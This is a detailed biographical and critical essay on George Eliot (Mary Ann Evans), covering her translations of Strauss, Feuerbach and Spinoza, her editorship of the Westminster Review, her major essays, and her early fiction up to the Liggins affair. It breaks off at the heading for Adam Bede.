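# George Eliot (Mary Ann Evans): Translator, Editor, Novelist and Essayist

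## Early life and the translations of Strauss, Feuerbach and Spinoza

George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans (1819–1880), the English novelist who wrote *Middlemarch* (1871–72). In her twenties and thirties she translated German and Latin works on religion and philosophy. From 1851 she helped to edit the *Westminster Review*, a radical London quarterly, and wrote long critical essays for it. She did not publish her first story or take the name George Eliot until 1857, when she was thirty-seven. She went on to write seven novels and a last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), a collection of essays and short portraits of human types.

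Evans grew up in Warwickshire, where her father managed the Arbury estate and valued land and timber for other owners. Maria Lewis, a governess at her school in Nuneaton, drew her into evangelical religion, a form of Protestantism that stressed personal conversion and strict conduct. At her next school, in Coventry, she led the other girls in prayer. In 1841 she and her widowed father moved to the edge of Coventry, where she met Charles Bray, a ribbon manufacturer and freethinker, and his wife Cara. She soon also met Cara's sister Sara Hennell, who became her closest correspondent. The sisters' brother, Charles Hennell, had written *An Inquiry Concerning the Origin of Christianity* (1838), which explains the religion's rise without miracles. By November 1841 Evans was warning Lewis that her thoughts might reach a result that would startle Lewis, and early in 1842 she refused to go to church.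 Her father placed the lease of their house with an agent, and she made plans to support herself by teaching. After about three weeks at her brother's house, she came home and went to church again, though her opinions had not changed.

Nearly all of this comes from letters and journals, which readers long had only as edited by her widower, John Walter Cross. He compiled *George Eliot's Life* (1885) largely from extracts and, by his own account, "pruned" every letter of what seemed irrelevant to him or he thought his wife would have wished omitted. He cut material about her intellectual life as well as her private life. For example, he printed her letter to Sara Hennell of 10 July 1854 without her complaint that the Coventry *Herald* had noticed her latest translation and said something about her. Gordon Haight's nine-volume edition of the letters (1954–78) restored a great deal of what Cross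 had left out.

### Strauss's *Life of Jesus* (1846)

Evans's first book was an English translation of *Das Leben Jesu, kritisch bearbeitet*, by the German theologian David Friedrich Strauss. Joseph Parkes of Birmingham and a group of friends wanted the translation and first entrusted it to Rufa Brabant, a doctor's daughter. Brabant married Charles Hennell in November 1843 and soon afterwards handed the work to Evans. Biographical summaries often leave Brabant's share vague, but two letters in Cross give some idea of its size. "My first page is 257", Evans told Sara Hennell in August 1844, and that October she thanked Brabant for a "very good translation" which she meant to use "to the last word". Brabant therefore probably drafted a long opening section, which Evans looked over. Evans translated the rest, and she and Sara Hennell corrected all the proofs.

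Translating Strauss was an enormous task for a woman of twenty-four. Petzold (2019) puts the German text at 1,500 pages, with many quotations in Hebrew, Greek and Latin. A Sotheby's sale catalogue notes that another English translation had come out in 1842–44, apparently without her knowledge. She translated six pages a day. In the summer of 1845, when subscriptions were slow to come in, she despaired of seeing the book in print, until Parkes and Charles Hennell collected £300. Her fee, by the usual account, was £20. John Chapman, later her employer, published the translation in June 1846 without her name.

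Strauss practised higher criticism, the study of who wrote the books of the Bible, when and why, and how far a historian can trust them. His treatment of Jesus's birth is typical of his method. Jesus came from Nazareth, in the north, yet Matthew and Luke both place his birth at Bethlehem, in the south.

Supernaturalist readers took both Matthew's and Luke's accounts of the birth of Jesus as history, including the angels and the guiding star. They believed God had announced through the prophet Micah that a ruler of Israel would come from Bethlehem, and had used a Roman census to bring Mary there in time. Strauss found problems with this reading even before the angels appear in the story. Luke ties the birth to the census of the governor Quirinius, which other evidence places about AD 6, but Matthew sets it in the reign of King Herod, who died about ten years earlier. The Romans had no reason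 to send Joseph to the town of his remote ancestors for a census, or to make Mary travel with him. The two writers also disagree about where the couple first lived. In Luke they live at Nazareth and go to Bethlehem to register, while Matthew seems to have them living at Bethlehem already and moving to Nazareth later, out of fear of Herod's son.

Rationalist interpreters of the generation before Strauss accepted the journey but explained the miracles as natural events. They took the census to be some earlier registration, the star to be a comet or a conjunction of planets, and the shepherds' vision to be a glow in the night air. Strauss had little patience with this approach, which preserves a bare event by discarding everything the evangelists cared to report, and has to add details, such as a comet, for which the text gives no evidence.

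Strauss himself reads the story as a myth, by which he means a story that a religious community forms, without intent to deceive, to express its beliefs and then takes for history. The first Christians believed that Jesus was the Messiah, the promised king of David's line. Micah had named David's town, Bethlehem, as the Messiah's birthplace, so they concluded that Jesus must have been born there, and stories grew up to explain how it had happened. This makes the contradictions easy to understand, because two tellers who were sure that Jesus was born in Bethlehem but didn't know how it had come about would probably give different accounts.

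The disagreement between Matthew and Luke is Strauss's strongest evidence that the story is myth. A match with prophecy proves little by itself, since followers might also have remembered a real birth at Bethlehem because it fitted the prophecy. Strauss also treats a breach of the laws of nature as a mark of myth, but this persuades only readers who already doubt miracles.

Evans was such a reader, and the work seems to have made her more sceptical than Hennell. He had looked for facts behind the miracle stories, supposing, for instance, that Joseph of Arimathea and Nicodemus knew what had become of the missing body of Jesus. When Evans reread the *Inquiry* in 1847, she still admired it greatly, but she admitted that she would call "shining ether" many things that Hennell treated as solid fact.

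Evans's well-known distress over the translation had more than one cause. In February 1846 Cara Bray reported that Evans was "Strauss-sick", that dissecting the story of the Crucifixion made her ill, and that only the sight of the figure of Christ above her desk helped her endure it. Yet Evans had also told Sara Hennell, "I am never pained when I think Strauss right". She objected when he took an idea with some general truth in it and worked it out in every detail as though it were a complete theory. Much of her remaining distress was fatigue. She complained of headaches and of "leathery Strauss", and found the last hundred pages dull because he had used up his principles earlier. By April, with the end in sight, she was enjoying him again, though she could not think of one person likely to read the book through.

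Her letters about the proofs show how closely she kept to the German. Charles Hennell wanted "habits of thought" for *Particularismus*, Strauss's word for the exclusiveness of a people who believe themselves chosen. Evans answered that this was not a translation, kept "particularism", and offered "exclusiveness" as a second choice. She also refused to translate *schwierig* ("difficult") as "important" merely because it read more smoothly.

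Strauss wrote a Latin preface calling the translation accurate and clear. The *Prospective Review* praised it as "word for word, thought for thought", and took the translator to be "evidently a man". The same reviewer dwelt on the word "granite", applied to the sayings of Jesus. Strauss had never used the word, and Evans admitted to Sara Hennell that it was "an impudent addition of mine" to fill out his metaphor.

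Lord Shaftesbury, the evangelical peer, called *Ecce Homo*, J. R. Seeley's life of Christ, the most pestilential book ever vomited from the jaws of hell. Many accounts mistakenly say he was describing Eliot's earlier translation of Strauss. The Spectator of 12 May 1866 reported the remark from a recent meeting of the Church Pastoral Aid Society.

### Feuerbach's *Essence of Christianity* (1854)

Evans took most trouble over Strauss's concluding dissertation, where he asks what remains of Christian doctrine once its historical basis is gone. He answers that the union of God and man, which the Church believed of one person, is true of humanity as a whole. Ludwig Feuerbach, a German philosopher of Strauss's generation, went further in *Das Wesen des Christentums* (1841) and applied a similar idea to God himself. Evans translated the second German edition in London in 1853 and 1854.

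1. Believers know God through his qualities: he is wise, just, loving, powerful. If every quality goes, nothing is left to believe in, for a being without qualities cannot be told apart from no being at all.
2. All these qualities are familiar from human life. People understand what a loving God would be because they know what love is. They make the quality divine by thinking away its limits.
3. The limits belong to individuals. One person knows little and dies, but the knowledge of the human species grows from generation to generation with no fixed boundary. The unlimited qualities of God are therefore the qualities of human nature, taken as a whole.
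4. Believers do not recognise them as human. They place them outside themselves, in a separate being, and then think of themselves as that being's creatures and servants. This is projection.
5. A statement about God is thus, properly understood, a statement about humanity. Theology is anthropology, in the old sense of the study of human nature.

Feuerbach wanted to reverse religion's statements, so that "God is love" becomes "love is divine", rather than dismiss religion as worthless. He thought the original form was a mistake that harmed believers, because whatever they gave to God they took from themselves and their neighbours.

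The obvious objection is that none of this shows that God does not exist. An idea can answer a human need, or grow out of human experience, and still be true, just as food exists even though people hunger for it. A believer can even agree that people find their own qualities in God, and explain this by saying that God made them in his image.

Feuerbach can reply that he argues first from what the idea of God contains, and not only from human need. On his view, someone who grants that God's qualities are human, and says that the real God is beyond description, no longer believes in God and has kept only the word. That is a good answer to the defender of an unknowable God, but not to the believer who says that God really is wise and loving and that human wisdom and love are copies. Against that believer Feuerbach argues from economy. If human nature accounts for the whole idea, including the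 puzzle of an unchanging God who suffers and pities, then a further being explains nothing. This is not a disproof, and how far it persuades depends on whether the reader has other grounds for belief, such as a revelation, which Feuerbach would also have to explain away.

English writers discuss Feuerbach's "projection theory" largely because of Evans's translation. Feuerbach's German verb is *vergegenständlichen*, to make something into an object, which a literal translator might have rendered as "objectifies". Evans wrote that man "projects his being into objectivity". Her wording made the idea vivid, but "projection" sounds more like a simple error than the process Feuerbach described. For him, as for Hegel before him, people ordinarily come to know themselves by putting something of themselves into objects, and religion is an early and indirect stage of that self-knowledge.

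Evans wrote to Sara Hennell on 29 April 1854, "With the ideas of Feuerbach I everywhere agree", adding that, left to herself, she would alter the phraseology considerably. She was sending part of the appendix in a literal draft, which she called "raw Feuerbach", and wanted to know what she must leave out for English readers, while keeping as much as possible. Cross does not print this letter, so readers who relied on his *Life* missed her plainest statement of belief from these years.

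Evans had expressed a view close to Feuerbach's in October 1843, when she wrote to Sara Hennell about her quarrel with her father. She said that agreement between intellects seemed unattainable and that people must turn to the "truth of feeling" as their only universal bond. Feuerbach's theory supported that view, because if the feelings in religion are about human goods, an unbeliever can share them without sharing the doctrine. Evans did not return to Christianity, but according to Humanists UK, she wrote to the Swiss painter François D'Albert Durade, some ten years after lodging with him in Geneva, that she no longer felt antagonism towards any faith that had expressed human sorrow and longing for purity.

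Feuerbach was less of a trial to translate than Strauss, though his style raised other problems. In a letter of 9 March 1854 she asked Sara Hennell whether English readers would tolerate the German habit of joining two prefixes to one adjective, as in "super- and contra-natural", or whether she should repeat the adjective each time. She expected to earn nothing from the book. Chapman published it in July with "Marian Evans" on the title page, the form of her name she now preferred. Cross calls this the only time her real name appeared in print, but Bridwell Library's exhibition note *George Eliot* describes a New York edition of the Strauss, dated 1856, that also names Marian Evans as translator.

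### Spinoza's *Ethics* (1854–56)

Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677), the Dutch philosopher whom Amsterdam's Jewish community expelled, had argued long before Feuerbach that people imagine God in their own likeness, as a ruler with purposes and favourites. He offered a different remedy from Feuerbach's in the *Ethics*, where God is the single infinite substance of which everything else is a modification. Spinoza sets out to prove this geometrically, from definitions and axioms. Evans had worked on a translation of his *Theological-Political Treatise* in 1849, during her father's last illness, when Cara Bray reported that it was "such a rest for her mind". She put the translation aside unfinished.

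She began translating the *Ethics* in Berlin on 5 November 1854. According to *Spinoza as Groundwork for Writing Fiction*, a review by the philosopher Steven Nadler (2020) of the first widely available edition of her translation, she translated and revised each of the five parts in turn, then revised the whole. She worked from Karl Hermann Bruder's recent Latin edition, which she compared with two older ones and with a German and a French translation. Where Bruder's text refers back to the wrong definition, she corrected the reference.

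The journal that Cross prints shows that she began Part IV of the Spinoza translation on 13 June 1855, at East Sheen near London, and translated Part V early in 1856, so he is wrong to say in his own narrative that she "nearly finished" the work at Berlin. On 19 February, at Richmond, she recorded that she had finished revising the translation. A month later she asked Charles Bray not to mention her name when it came out. George Henry Lewes, the critic with whom she now lived, had made the agreement with the publisher Henry Bohn, but the two men fell out over a payment of £75, and the translation did not come out.

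The manuscript passed to Lewes's family, and Yale acquired it from his granddaughter in 1942. Thomas Deegan edited it in 1981 for the University of Salzburg, in a small printing that soon became hard to find. Clare Carlisle's 2020 edition for Princeton University Press included photographs of the manuscript and a record of many of Evans's revisions, and let readers judge the translation as philosophy. Nadler, a Spinoza specialist, finds the translation just as good and serviceable as R. H. M. Elwes's 1880s version, which was the standard English text for nearly a century. If Bohn had published Evans's translation, it would have been the first complete English *Ethics*, as far as anyone knows.

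The definition of substance, on which the rest of Part I depends, shows how Evans and Elwes differ as translators. Spinoza writes that substance is *quod in se est et per se concipitur*. Evans translates this as "that which exists in itself and is conceived through, or by means of, itself", and Elwes as "that which is in itself, and is conceived through itself". Nadler calls Evans's "by means of" superfluous and her "exists" less literal than "is". The second point may matter more than it seems, because Spinoza sets out to prove a few propositions later that existence belongs to the nature of substance, and a definition that already contains the word "exists" could seem to assume the result. Evans's translation of the second half of the definition is better than Elwes's. Spinoza writes that the concept of substance does not *need* the concept of another thing from which to be formed. Evans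 keeps the verb, writing that it "does not require for its formation the conception of anything else". Elwes writes that the conception "can be formed independently", which changes the claim from what is needed to what is possible.

Evans doubted that even an accurate translation of Spinoza would do much good. When Bray asked her about publishing one, she advised against it in a December 1849 reply, writing that after a translator has put the Latin faithfully into English, there remains "another yet more difficult process of translation for the reader to effect". The way to make Spinoza accessible, she thought, was to study his books, then shut them and give an analysis. She saw a different kind of loss in translated poetry. In Berlin she compared *Hamlet* with August Wilhelm Schlegel's German version, which she found close and often admirable, but almost always weaker where Shakespeare's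 language is strong and concrete. She thought Hamlet's prose speeches lost all their felicity.

She still thought translation worth doing well. In "Translation and Translators", an article for the weekly *Leader* in October 1855, when her translation of the *Ethics* was well advanced, she ranked a good translator far below a good original author but far above a feeble one. She expected translators to have patience, strict fidelity and a sense of responsibility for another person's mind. She never wrote the analysis of Spinoza that she had recommended to Bray.

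## Editing the Westminster Review and the case for realism

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham founded the *Westminster Review*, a radical quarterly, in 1823 with his own money. He wanted it to rival the two great reviews of the day, the Whig *Edinburgh* and the Tory *Quarterly*. All three printed long unsigned essays, most of which started from a new book. The *Westminster* was influential despite its small readership. In 1851 it had about 1,000 subscribers, while its rivals sold roughly 7,000 and 8,000 copies, according to Fionnuala Dillane's *The Character of Editress* (2011), a study of Evans's editorship.

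That May the owner, William Hickson, offered the Review to John Chapman, the bookseller and publisher at 142 Strand who had published Evans's translation of Strauss. Hickson asked £350 and settled for £300, as Hutchinson records in *George Eliot and the Westminster Review* (1967), and Chapman completed the purchase in October. Chapman had energy and advanced opinions but little schooling. James Martineau, a leading Unitarian preacher, thought the Review would be "conclusively ruined" if Chapman edited it, a remark that Rosemary Ashton quotes in *Glimpses of Life at 142 Strand* (2007).

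Evans was the obvious person to help. She had reviewed R. W. Mackay's *The Progress of the Intellect* for the *Westminster* of January 1851, and in the same month she took a room at 142 Strand, hoping to add to the £90 a year she had from her father. But Chapman shared the house with his wife and his mistress, who both grew jealous of Evans, and in March she left for Coventry. Chapman came there at the end of May with a prospectus to write. According to his diary, he wrote most of a draft and gave it to her to finish, and she went without dinner to work on it. She returned to the Strand in September.

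Chapman set out the finances in an appeal to backers, the *Prospectus for the Westminster Review* of 10 October 1851. He would pay contributors £12 12s. per sheet of sixteen pages, so a forty-page article would earn its writer about £31. At the existing circulation he expected to lose £500 a year, before any profit for the publisher or pay for an editor. Evans, who corrected the articles, therefore worked for no wage, though Dillane notes that Chapman offered her room and board.

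### The unnamed editor, 1852–54

Evans and Chapman agreed to keep her position secret. On 9 June 1851 she wrote to Chapman, proposing that he present himself as the responsible person for the time being and say that he employed an editor whose ability he trusted. No woman had edited a quarterly of this standing, and some contributors would have minded. She asked one friend not to speak of her "in the character of Editress" in front of Francis Newman. She had heard that he had "no high esteem of woman's powers and functions".

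She edited ten issues, from January 1852 to April 1854. Her letter to Chapman of 24–25 July 1852, written on holiday at Broadstairs, shows what the job involved. She approves twenty-six pages for the historian J. A. Froude. The chemist Samuel Brown has refused an article for October, so she suggests George Henry Lewes on Lamarck, adding that Lewes's articles are defective but the best of the kind they can get. She envies an article on Pre-Raphaelitism that a rival has advertised, and wants to recruit one of the rival's writers, David Masson. She also encloses a note for Charlotte Brontë.

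Much of her other work was drudgery. She cut long articles, supplied headings and read proofs. Brown was furious at what she took out of his piece on atomic theory. When Martineau took offence over a payment, Evans wrote the apology and Chapman signed it. The Review's dependence on her became plain at the end of 1852, when she left London after her brother-in-law died. Chapman had to read nearly all the proofs himself. The January number went to press late, with more mistakes than usual, and carried the wrong advertisement for George Combe, an Edinburgh phrenologist whose support the Review badly needed.

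Evans thought the Review should publish writers whose beliefs she did not share. She told Chapman that she disagreed with Martineau, who believed in free will and a personal God, while she believed that human actions follow necessarily from their causes. She wrote that if she owned the Review, it would not represent his school. But she argued that Martineau, Newman, Froude and John Stuart Mill could all write more openly in the *Westminster* than anywhere else, and that since each could not have a periodical to himself, they should share one. She called this "Editorial compromise".

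The first number had articles by the radical politician W. J. Fox on parliamentary reform, W. R. Greg on employers and their workers, Newman on direct legislation and Martineau on Christian ethics. In the second, Herbert Spencer, then an almost unknown journalist on *The Economist*, published "A Theory of Population". He argued that population presses on the food supply, and that this pressure weeds out the less able and forces the rest to grow more intelligent. Because more intelligent creatures breed more slowly, he thought, the pressure would eventually ease. The article described the survival of the ablest seven years before *On the Origin of Species*, but Spencer used the idea to explain human progress, whereas Darwin used it to explain the origin of new species. The article suited the Review, whose prospectus had announced a "Law of Progress" and stated that institutions last when they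 have developed gradually.

The new series also changed how the Review covered new books. Earlier editors had put short notices at the back, in no particular order. From January 1852 each number closed with four surveys of recent literature, one each for England, America, Germany and France, which together covered more than a hundred books. The *Examiner* called the idea "very good", and subscriptions rose during the year. Dillane credits the design to Evans but admits that there is no documentary proof. Her evidence is that Evans stitched the sections together and that Chapman, listing the contents for Combe, put all four under one heading as if the arrangement meant little to him. Chapman's diary records that on 29 May 1851, while the two were writing the prospectus, Evans agreed to write an article on foreign literature for every number. The plan therefore dates from their first week of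 work together, but the entry doesn't show which of them thought of it.

Chapman, however, wrote to Combe on 5 April 1852 that he himself decided on all the articles, "with the aid and counsel of Miss Evans". The need for secrecy does not explain this, since Combe already knew what Evans did. Chapman was trying to reassure a nervous supporter and may have overstated his control, but he owned the Review and could overrule her. Dillane's own phrase, a "loosely defined coeditor role", fits the letters better than the claim that Evans was the real editor and Chapman a figurehead.

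By February 1853 she wanted to run away from the work, but stayed because the Review "would be a great deal worse if I were not here". She moved to her own lodgings later that year and gave up the editorship the following spring.

### "Dr Cumming" and "Silly Novels"

Evans went on writing for the *Westminster* as a paid contributor, and also wrote for the *Leader* and the *Saturday Review*. She no longer had to keep contributors happy, and this shows in "Evangelical Teaching: Dr Cumming" (October 1855). John Cumming, minister of the Scottish church in Covent Garden, was a fashionable preacher whose books on biblical prophecy sold in large numbers. Evans, who had held similar doctrines as a girl, accuses him of "unscrupulosity of statement", of misreporting what sceptics believe and then refuting it, and of repeating arguments that any informed person knew to be worthless.

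Evans argues that Cumming's doctrine has spoiled his sense of what honesty requires, not that he knowingly lies. A man who thinks he will be damned unless he believes certain propositions cannot calmly ask whether they are true, any more than a man swimming for his life can take measurements of the storm. She thinks the doctrine also damages his charity. Cumming taught that an action is good only if done for the glory of God, which leaves ordinary kindness with no value of its own, and he wrote of Catholics and unbelievers as God's enemies. Feuerbach had complained that believers take from their neighbours what they give to God, and Evans makes the same complaint about a living preacher, with examples.

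Her explanation is plausible for Cumming, but one man's books can't show that the doctrine made him what he was. Plenty of evangelicals believed the same things and were truthful and kind. Evans grants this, saying that human nature is stronger and wider than religious systems. She can still fairly claim that such a creed gives a careless or uncharitable man a religious excuse for his faults.

In her comic essay "Silly Novels by Lady Novelists" (October 1856), Evans sorts these novels into types. In the "mind-and-millinery" type, the heroine is an heiress with dazzling eyes and wit who reads the Bible in the original languages. In the "oracular" type, the author tries to settle the great questions of theology and philosophy without knowing either subject. In the evangelical romances, a handsome young curate replaces the guardsman of other novels. Evans asks why their authors never write about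 religion among working people, where she thinks its real drama lies.

She objects to these books partly because they harm other women. A man who thinks education is wasted on women will take a heroine who parades her Greek as proof. She also blames reviewers, whose praise for a woman writer, she says, reaches "boiling pitch" when her talent is at zero and drops to freezing when she is excellent. She says they have treated Charlotte Brontë and Elizabeth Gaskell as severely as they treat men. In her view, the silly novelists more often lack hard work and a sense of responsibility for what they publish than intellect. She had asked nearly the same of translators a year earlier. She argues that a lack of schooling does not keep women from writing good fiction, because the novel has no fixed rules and needs only "genuine observation, humour, and passion".

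### "The Natural History of German Life" (July 1856)

Three months before "Silly Novels", Evans had explained why observation mattered so much. Her essay "The Natural History of German Life" was about Wilhelm Heinrich Riehl, who had walked over much of Germany to study its people. She began reading Riehl's *Land und Leute* on 29 April 1856. That same month, in a review of John Ruskin's *Modern Painters*, she praised Ruskin's realism, which she defined as the doctrine that artists reach truth and beauty through "a humble and faithful study of nature". In the Riehl essay she applied the doctrine to pictures of working people and gave a moral reason for it.

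She opens with the word "railways". A man who seldom travels will think of a timetable, his local station and some length of track. Someone who has been a navvy, an engineer, a passenger, a shareholder and a landowner negotiating with the company will think of nearly everything that matters about a railway. The first man may still talk fluently about future lines in Madagascar. She suspects that most people who theorise or make laws about "the masses" know them about as well as he knows railways.

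Her first premise is that general statements and statistics about the poor move only people who already care, because such appeals need "a sympathy ready-made". Learning how many farm labourers are hungry, for example, will not move someone who has no feeling for them.

Evans argues that a great artist can surprise "even the trivial and the selfish" into attending to a life that is not their own. Her examples are the fisherman's cottage in Scott's *The Antiquary*, Wordsworth's poem about Poor Susan, a country girl in London, and Charles Kingsley's tailor Alton Locke gazing over a gate at the first wood he has ever seen. She calls this attention only "the raw material of moral sentiment", from which sympathy may grow. By sympathy she means feeling one's way into the inner life of someone unlike oneself.

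This was a pointed claim to publish in Bentham's Review. His circle had valued poems and novels only so far as they increased general happiness, and Bentham, as Hutchinson recalls, dismissed all poetry as misrepresentation. Evans agrees that writing should be judged by its usefulness, but argues that good novels are more useful than sermons and philosophical dissertations.

Her next premise is that readers of social novels believe what they read. Opera peasants in laced bodices do no harm, because nobody takes them for real ones. But a novelist who claims to show the people as they are, to readers who have no other acquaintance with them, decides what those readers will feel for. If the picture is false, their sympathy goes to "a false object instead of the true one". A good moral purpose does not help, because readers need to learn to feel for "the peasant in all his coarse apathy", and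 a novel about a heroic peasant will not teach them to.

Evans's chief example is Dickens, though she does not name him. She thinks he captures the speech and manners of the London poor with the accuracy of a photograph but badly misrepresents their feelings, above all in his impossibly virtuous poor children, who encourage the belief that refined morality can grow out of ignorance and poverty. Her argument implies, though she doesn't say so, that a reader who has wept over such a child will lose that sympathy on meeting a real one who steals. This step needs more support than she gives it. Dickens's false picture may have moved some readers to look at the real poor, which is what she wants art to do.

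A harder problem is that realists also select and shape their material, as Evans does in this essay. She describes haymakers who look merry from across a field but whose laughter, closer up, is coarse and taunting. She chose that detail as deliberately as any painter chose to show a peasant smiling. Just before this, she compares the English peasant's slow gaze and heavy walk to a camel's, which is hardly free of prejudice.

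The essay does not require art without selection. Evans complains that painters look "into literature instead of life" for their subjects, so that one jolly ploughman is copied from another. She asks for an observer who has neither "a foregone conclusion" nor a professional point of view, and who gives specific facts that other people can check. This is a good but incomplete answer. A writer who starts from observation can find out that he was wrong, but the readers who most need a true picture are the least able to recognise it. Evans herself trusts Riehl partly because he says in his preface that he set out with no party views, and she accepts that his conservatism simply grew out of what he saw.

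Sympathy may also fail to produce just action. A reader can cry over a labourer and do nothing for him, or support a law that makes him worse off. Evans recognises the second danger. She writes that people need true knowledge of the poor to "check our theories" as well as to guide their feelings, and most of the article consists of cases from Riehl in which well-meaning people went wrong without it. In 1848 German revolutionaries welcomed crowds of peasants who supposedly shared their aims. Many of the peasants had understood the "partition" of property to mean free firewood and grazing, and lost interest when they learned they might have to give up land of their own. Reforming officials also went wrong when they overrode village customs in the name of enlightenment. Evans argues that economics alone cannot tell a statesman how to treat a particular class in a particular place, just as physics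 alone cannot tell anyone how to keep sea creatures alive in a tank.

In her view, sympathy gives people a motive and knowledge guides how they act on it. This leaves out justice. Riehl's villagers wanted to keep strangers from settling among them. A reader might fully understand and share this feeling without knowing whether the strangers had a right to come. A landlord might use a close understanding of his labourers to keep their wages down. Evans's preference for slow growth over reform by decree also tends to favour whoever already holds power. She compares society to a language, which would lose its music and wit if someone rebuilt it on rational lines. The comparison is a fine one, but it overlooks the hardship, such as hunger, that flaws in a society can cause.

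### Journalism and the novelist

Critics have often read these essays as the future novelist's manifesto, but Dillane disputes this in *Before George Eliot* (2013). She argues that Evans was a journalist earning her living, who adapted her voice to each periodical and wrote in the combative manner that editors and readers expected. Andrew Thompson, in *George Eliot, Early and Late* (2015), finds the argument persuasive, and Susan David Bernstein, in *Paratexts, Personae, and the Public* (2014), welcomes Dillane's refusal to treat the journalism as mere apprentice work.

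The proportions of the Riehl article support Dillane. Most of its twenty-nine pages summarise Riehl on such matters as fur caps, lawsuits and river systems, and only a few contain the famous remarks on art. The tone of the essays may come largely from the periodical, but Evans did not adopt the belief behind the remarks on art to suit it. She had told Sara Hennell in 1843, long before she wrote for the *Westminster*, that feeling was the one bond people could all share.

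The influence of the editing itself is harder to trace, because Evans's journal for these years is missing, the Review's records are lost, and she was unpaid and so left no accounts. Dillane looks for that influence in Evans's grasp of the trade and her sense of an audience. Evans worried, for instance, that Samuel Brown would show off his learning and produce "a striking article, instead of a popular and useful one". The Victorian Web's review of Dillane's book also stresses how Evans's work for different periodicals shaped the voices of her fiction.

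Ashton finds the preparation in Evans's letters home as well as in her articles. In October 1851, when the Swedish novelist Fredrika Bremer was staying at 142 Strand, Evans told Charles Bray that Bremer was "a repulsive person". After Bremer played the piano at one of Chapman's parties and told a pretty story at breakfast in broken English, Evans wrote again to say that she was beginning to repent.

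## The partnership with Lewes and the novels

Evans met George Henry Lewes in 1851, when she was working for Chapman and he was literary editor of the *Leader*. Lewes had tried business, medicine and the stage before he settled on writing. In his *Biographical History of Philosophy* (1845–46), he presented the history of metaphysics as a long failure to know the unknowable. He later wrote a book on Auguste Comte, the French philosopher who wanted to limit knowledge to observable facts and the laws that connect them. His life of Goethe (1855) won him readers in Germany as well. From the mid-1850s he turned to science, first studying sea creatures, then physiology and psychology. In *Problems of Life and Mind* (1874–79), he treated mind and body as two aspects of one living organism and argued that biology alone cannot explain why minds differ, because society forms them too.

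Lewes could not marry Evans because he already had a wife. He and Agnes Jervis had married in 1841 and agreed to an open marriage, and she later had four children by Thornton Hunt, Lewes's co-founder at the *Leader*. Lewes let himself be registered as the father of a child he knew to be Hunt's. Legally, he had therefore condoned the adultery and could not divorce her for it. In July 1854 he and Evans left for Germany together, and they lived as husband and wife until he died in 1878. The relationship harmed her social life more than his. Ashton, in *How George Eliot came to write fiction* (2009), points out that Lewes still visited the London clubs, while even Evans's best women friends stayed away from the couple's lodgings in Richmond.

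### The first stories and the pen name

Years earlier Evans had written the opening chapter of a novel, a description of a Staffordshire village, and in Berlin she read it to Lewes. He admired it but doubted that she could write dramatic scenes, which work through speech and action. Her success as an essayist persuaded him that she should at least try, and at Tenby, in the summer of 1856, he urged her to begin at once. According to her journal for 6 December 1857, the title "The Sad Fortunes of the Reverend Amos Barton" came to her one morning as she dozed in bed. She started the story on 22 September, after finishing "Silly Novels". A scene at a farmhouse convinced Lewes that she could write dialogue. He was still unsure about pathos, so he went into town one evening and left her alone to write the death of Amos's wife, Milly. They both cried when she read it to him, and he told her, "I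 think your pathos is better than your fun."

Lewes sent the story to John Blackwood, the Edinburgh publisher, on 6 November as the work of a friend. Joanne Shattock shows in *George Eliot, G. H. Lewes, and the House of Blackwood 1856–60* (2020) that Lewes had better connections elsewhere, but Blackwood had just published Lewes's articles on marine life and had proved a careful, friendly editor. Blackwood praised Milly's death, complained that the author described characters instead of letting them act, and asked to see more before committing himself. Lewes answered that his friend was discouraged, and Blackwood agreed to print. "Amos Barton" opened the January 1857 number of *Blackwood's Magazine*, and a cheque for fifty guineas followed.

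On 4 February 1857 Evans gave the firm the name George Eliot, "as a tub to throw to the whale in case of curious inquiries". Ashton finds several motives for the pen name. Evans's own name would have linked the book to the scandal of her life with Lewes. She was also afraid of failing, though any pen name would have protected her from that. She chose a man's name because she wanted to write about men and women at work as well as in love, and she knew that reviewers judged women's novels by different standards. The disguise convinced most people. A party of listeners was sure that a Cambridge clergyman had written "Amos Barton", and Thackeray said that the author was not a woman. Dickens suspected that the author was a woman because of what he called "womanly touches". Blackwood learned the truth on 28 February 1858, when he called at Richmond and asked whether he was to see George Eliot this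 time.

The series, *Scenes of Clerical Life*, ran through 1857 and came out in two volumes in January 1858. Amos Barton is a dull, bald curate whose parishioners gossip about him until his wife's death makes them pity him. In "Mr Gilfil's Love Story" a young Italian woman, Caterina, loves a worthless captain and sets out to stab him. Blackwood wanted Caterina to have more dignity and suggested that she only dream of the dagger. Eliot refused. She told him that she was inclined to portray "mixed human beings" in a way that called forth "tolerant judgment, pity, and sympathy", and that she could not change anything she felt to be true in character. "Inconsistencies and weaknesses are not untrue", she added. In "Janet's Repentance" an evangelical curate helps a lawyer's battered wife to stop drinking. Less than two years after attacking Cumming, Eliot made a man of similar doctrine the kindest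 person in the story. Blackwood's coolness towards the story's early parts annoyed her so much that she ended the series with it.

These letters complicate the usual picture of Lewes as the protector who managed everything. He did ask Blackwood to go easy on her, and by November 1859 he was complaining to Blackwood that he spent his time declining other publishers' offers. Blackwood, writing to his brother that December, found him ["much the keener of the two"]. But Margaret Oliphant, who read the firm's correspondence in the 1890s, noticed that Eliot handled her own business clear-headedly in the early years. Rilett (2017) goes further and questions each part of the story of Lewes's selfless devotion, from his handling of her contracts to his management of her time. Eliot herself recorded his encouragement in 1856, which is good evidence for it even though she wrote in gratitude and after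 the stories had succeeded, but there is much weaker evidence that she could not have dealt with publishers without him.

### The Liggins affair

Readers around Nuneaton recognised local people in the *Scenes* and concluded that a local man must have written the stories. The only writer they could think of was Joseph Liggins, a poor former journalist who had been to Cambridge. Eliot and Lewes at first thought the rumour useful cover, according to Exploring Eliot's *The Man who wasn't George*. In April 1859 H. Anders, a country rector, told *The Times* that Liggins was the author and that anyone in Nuneaton could confirm it. The next day the paper printed a denial signed George Eliot, which Lewes probably wrote.

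["This myth about Liggins is getting serious"], Eliot told Blackwood on 20 April. The neighbours' story was a myth even in Strauss's sense, because they had supplied the author their beliefs required without meaning to deceive anyone. Liggins was less innocent, since he let his friends think that he had written the books and that Blackwood was cheating him. By June *The Spectator* was reporting on a subscription to relieve his poverty. Blackwood's firm denied his claim in *The Times*, still calling the author "him". On 25 June Eliot drafted an angrier letter to the paper, which was never published. In it she called Liggins a swindler if he had knowingly taken money meant for the author.

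By then she had begun to tell her friends, and the secret soon came out, partly because of Liggins and partly because people in literary London, including Chapman, had already guessed it. Liggins's chief supporter, a curate named Quirk, admitted that autumn that Liggins had deceived him. Others still doubted that a woman could have written the books.

### *Adam Bede* (1859)
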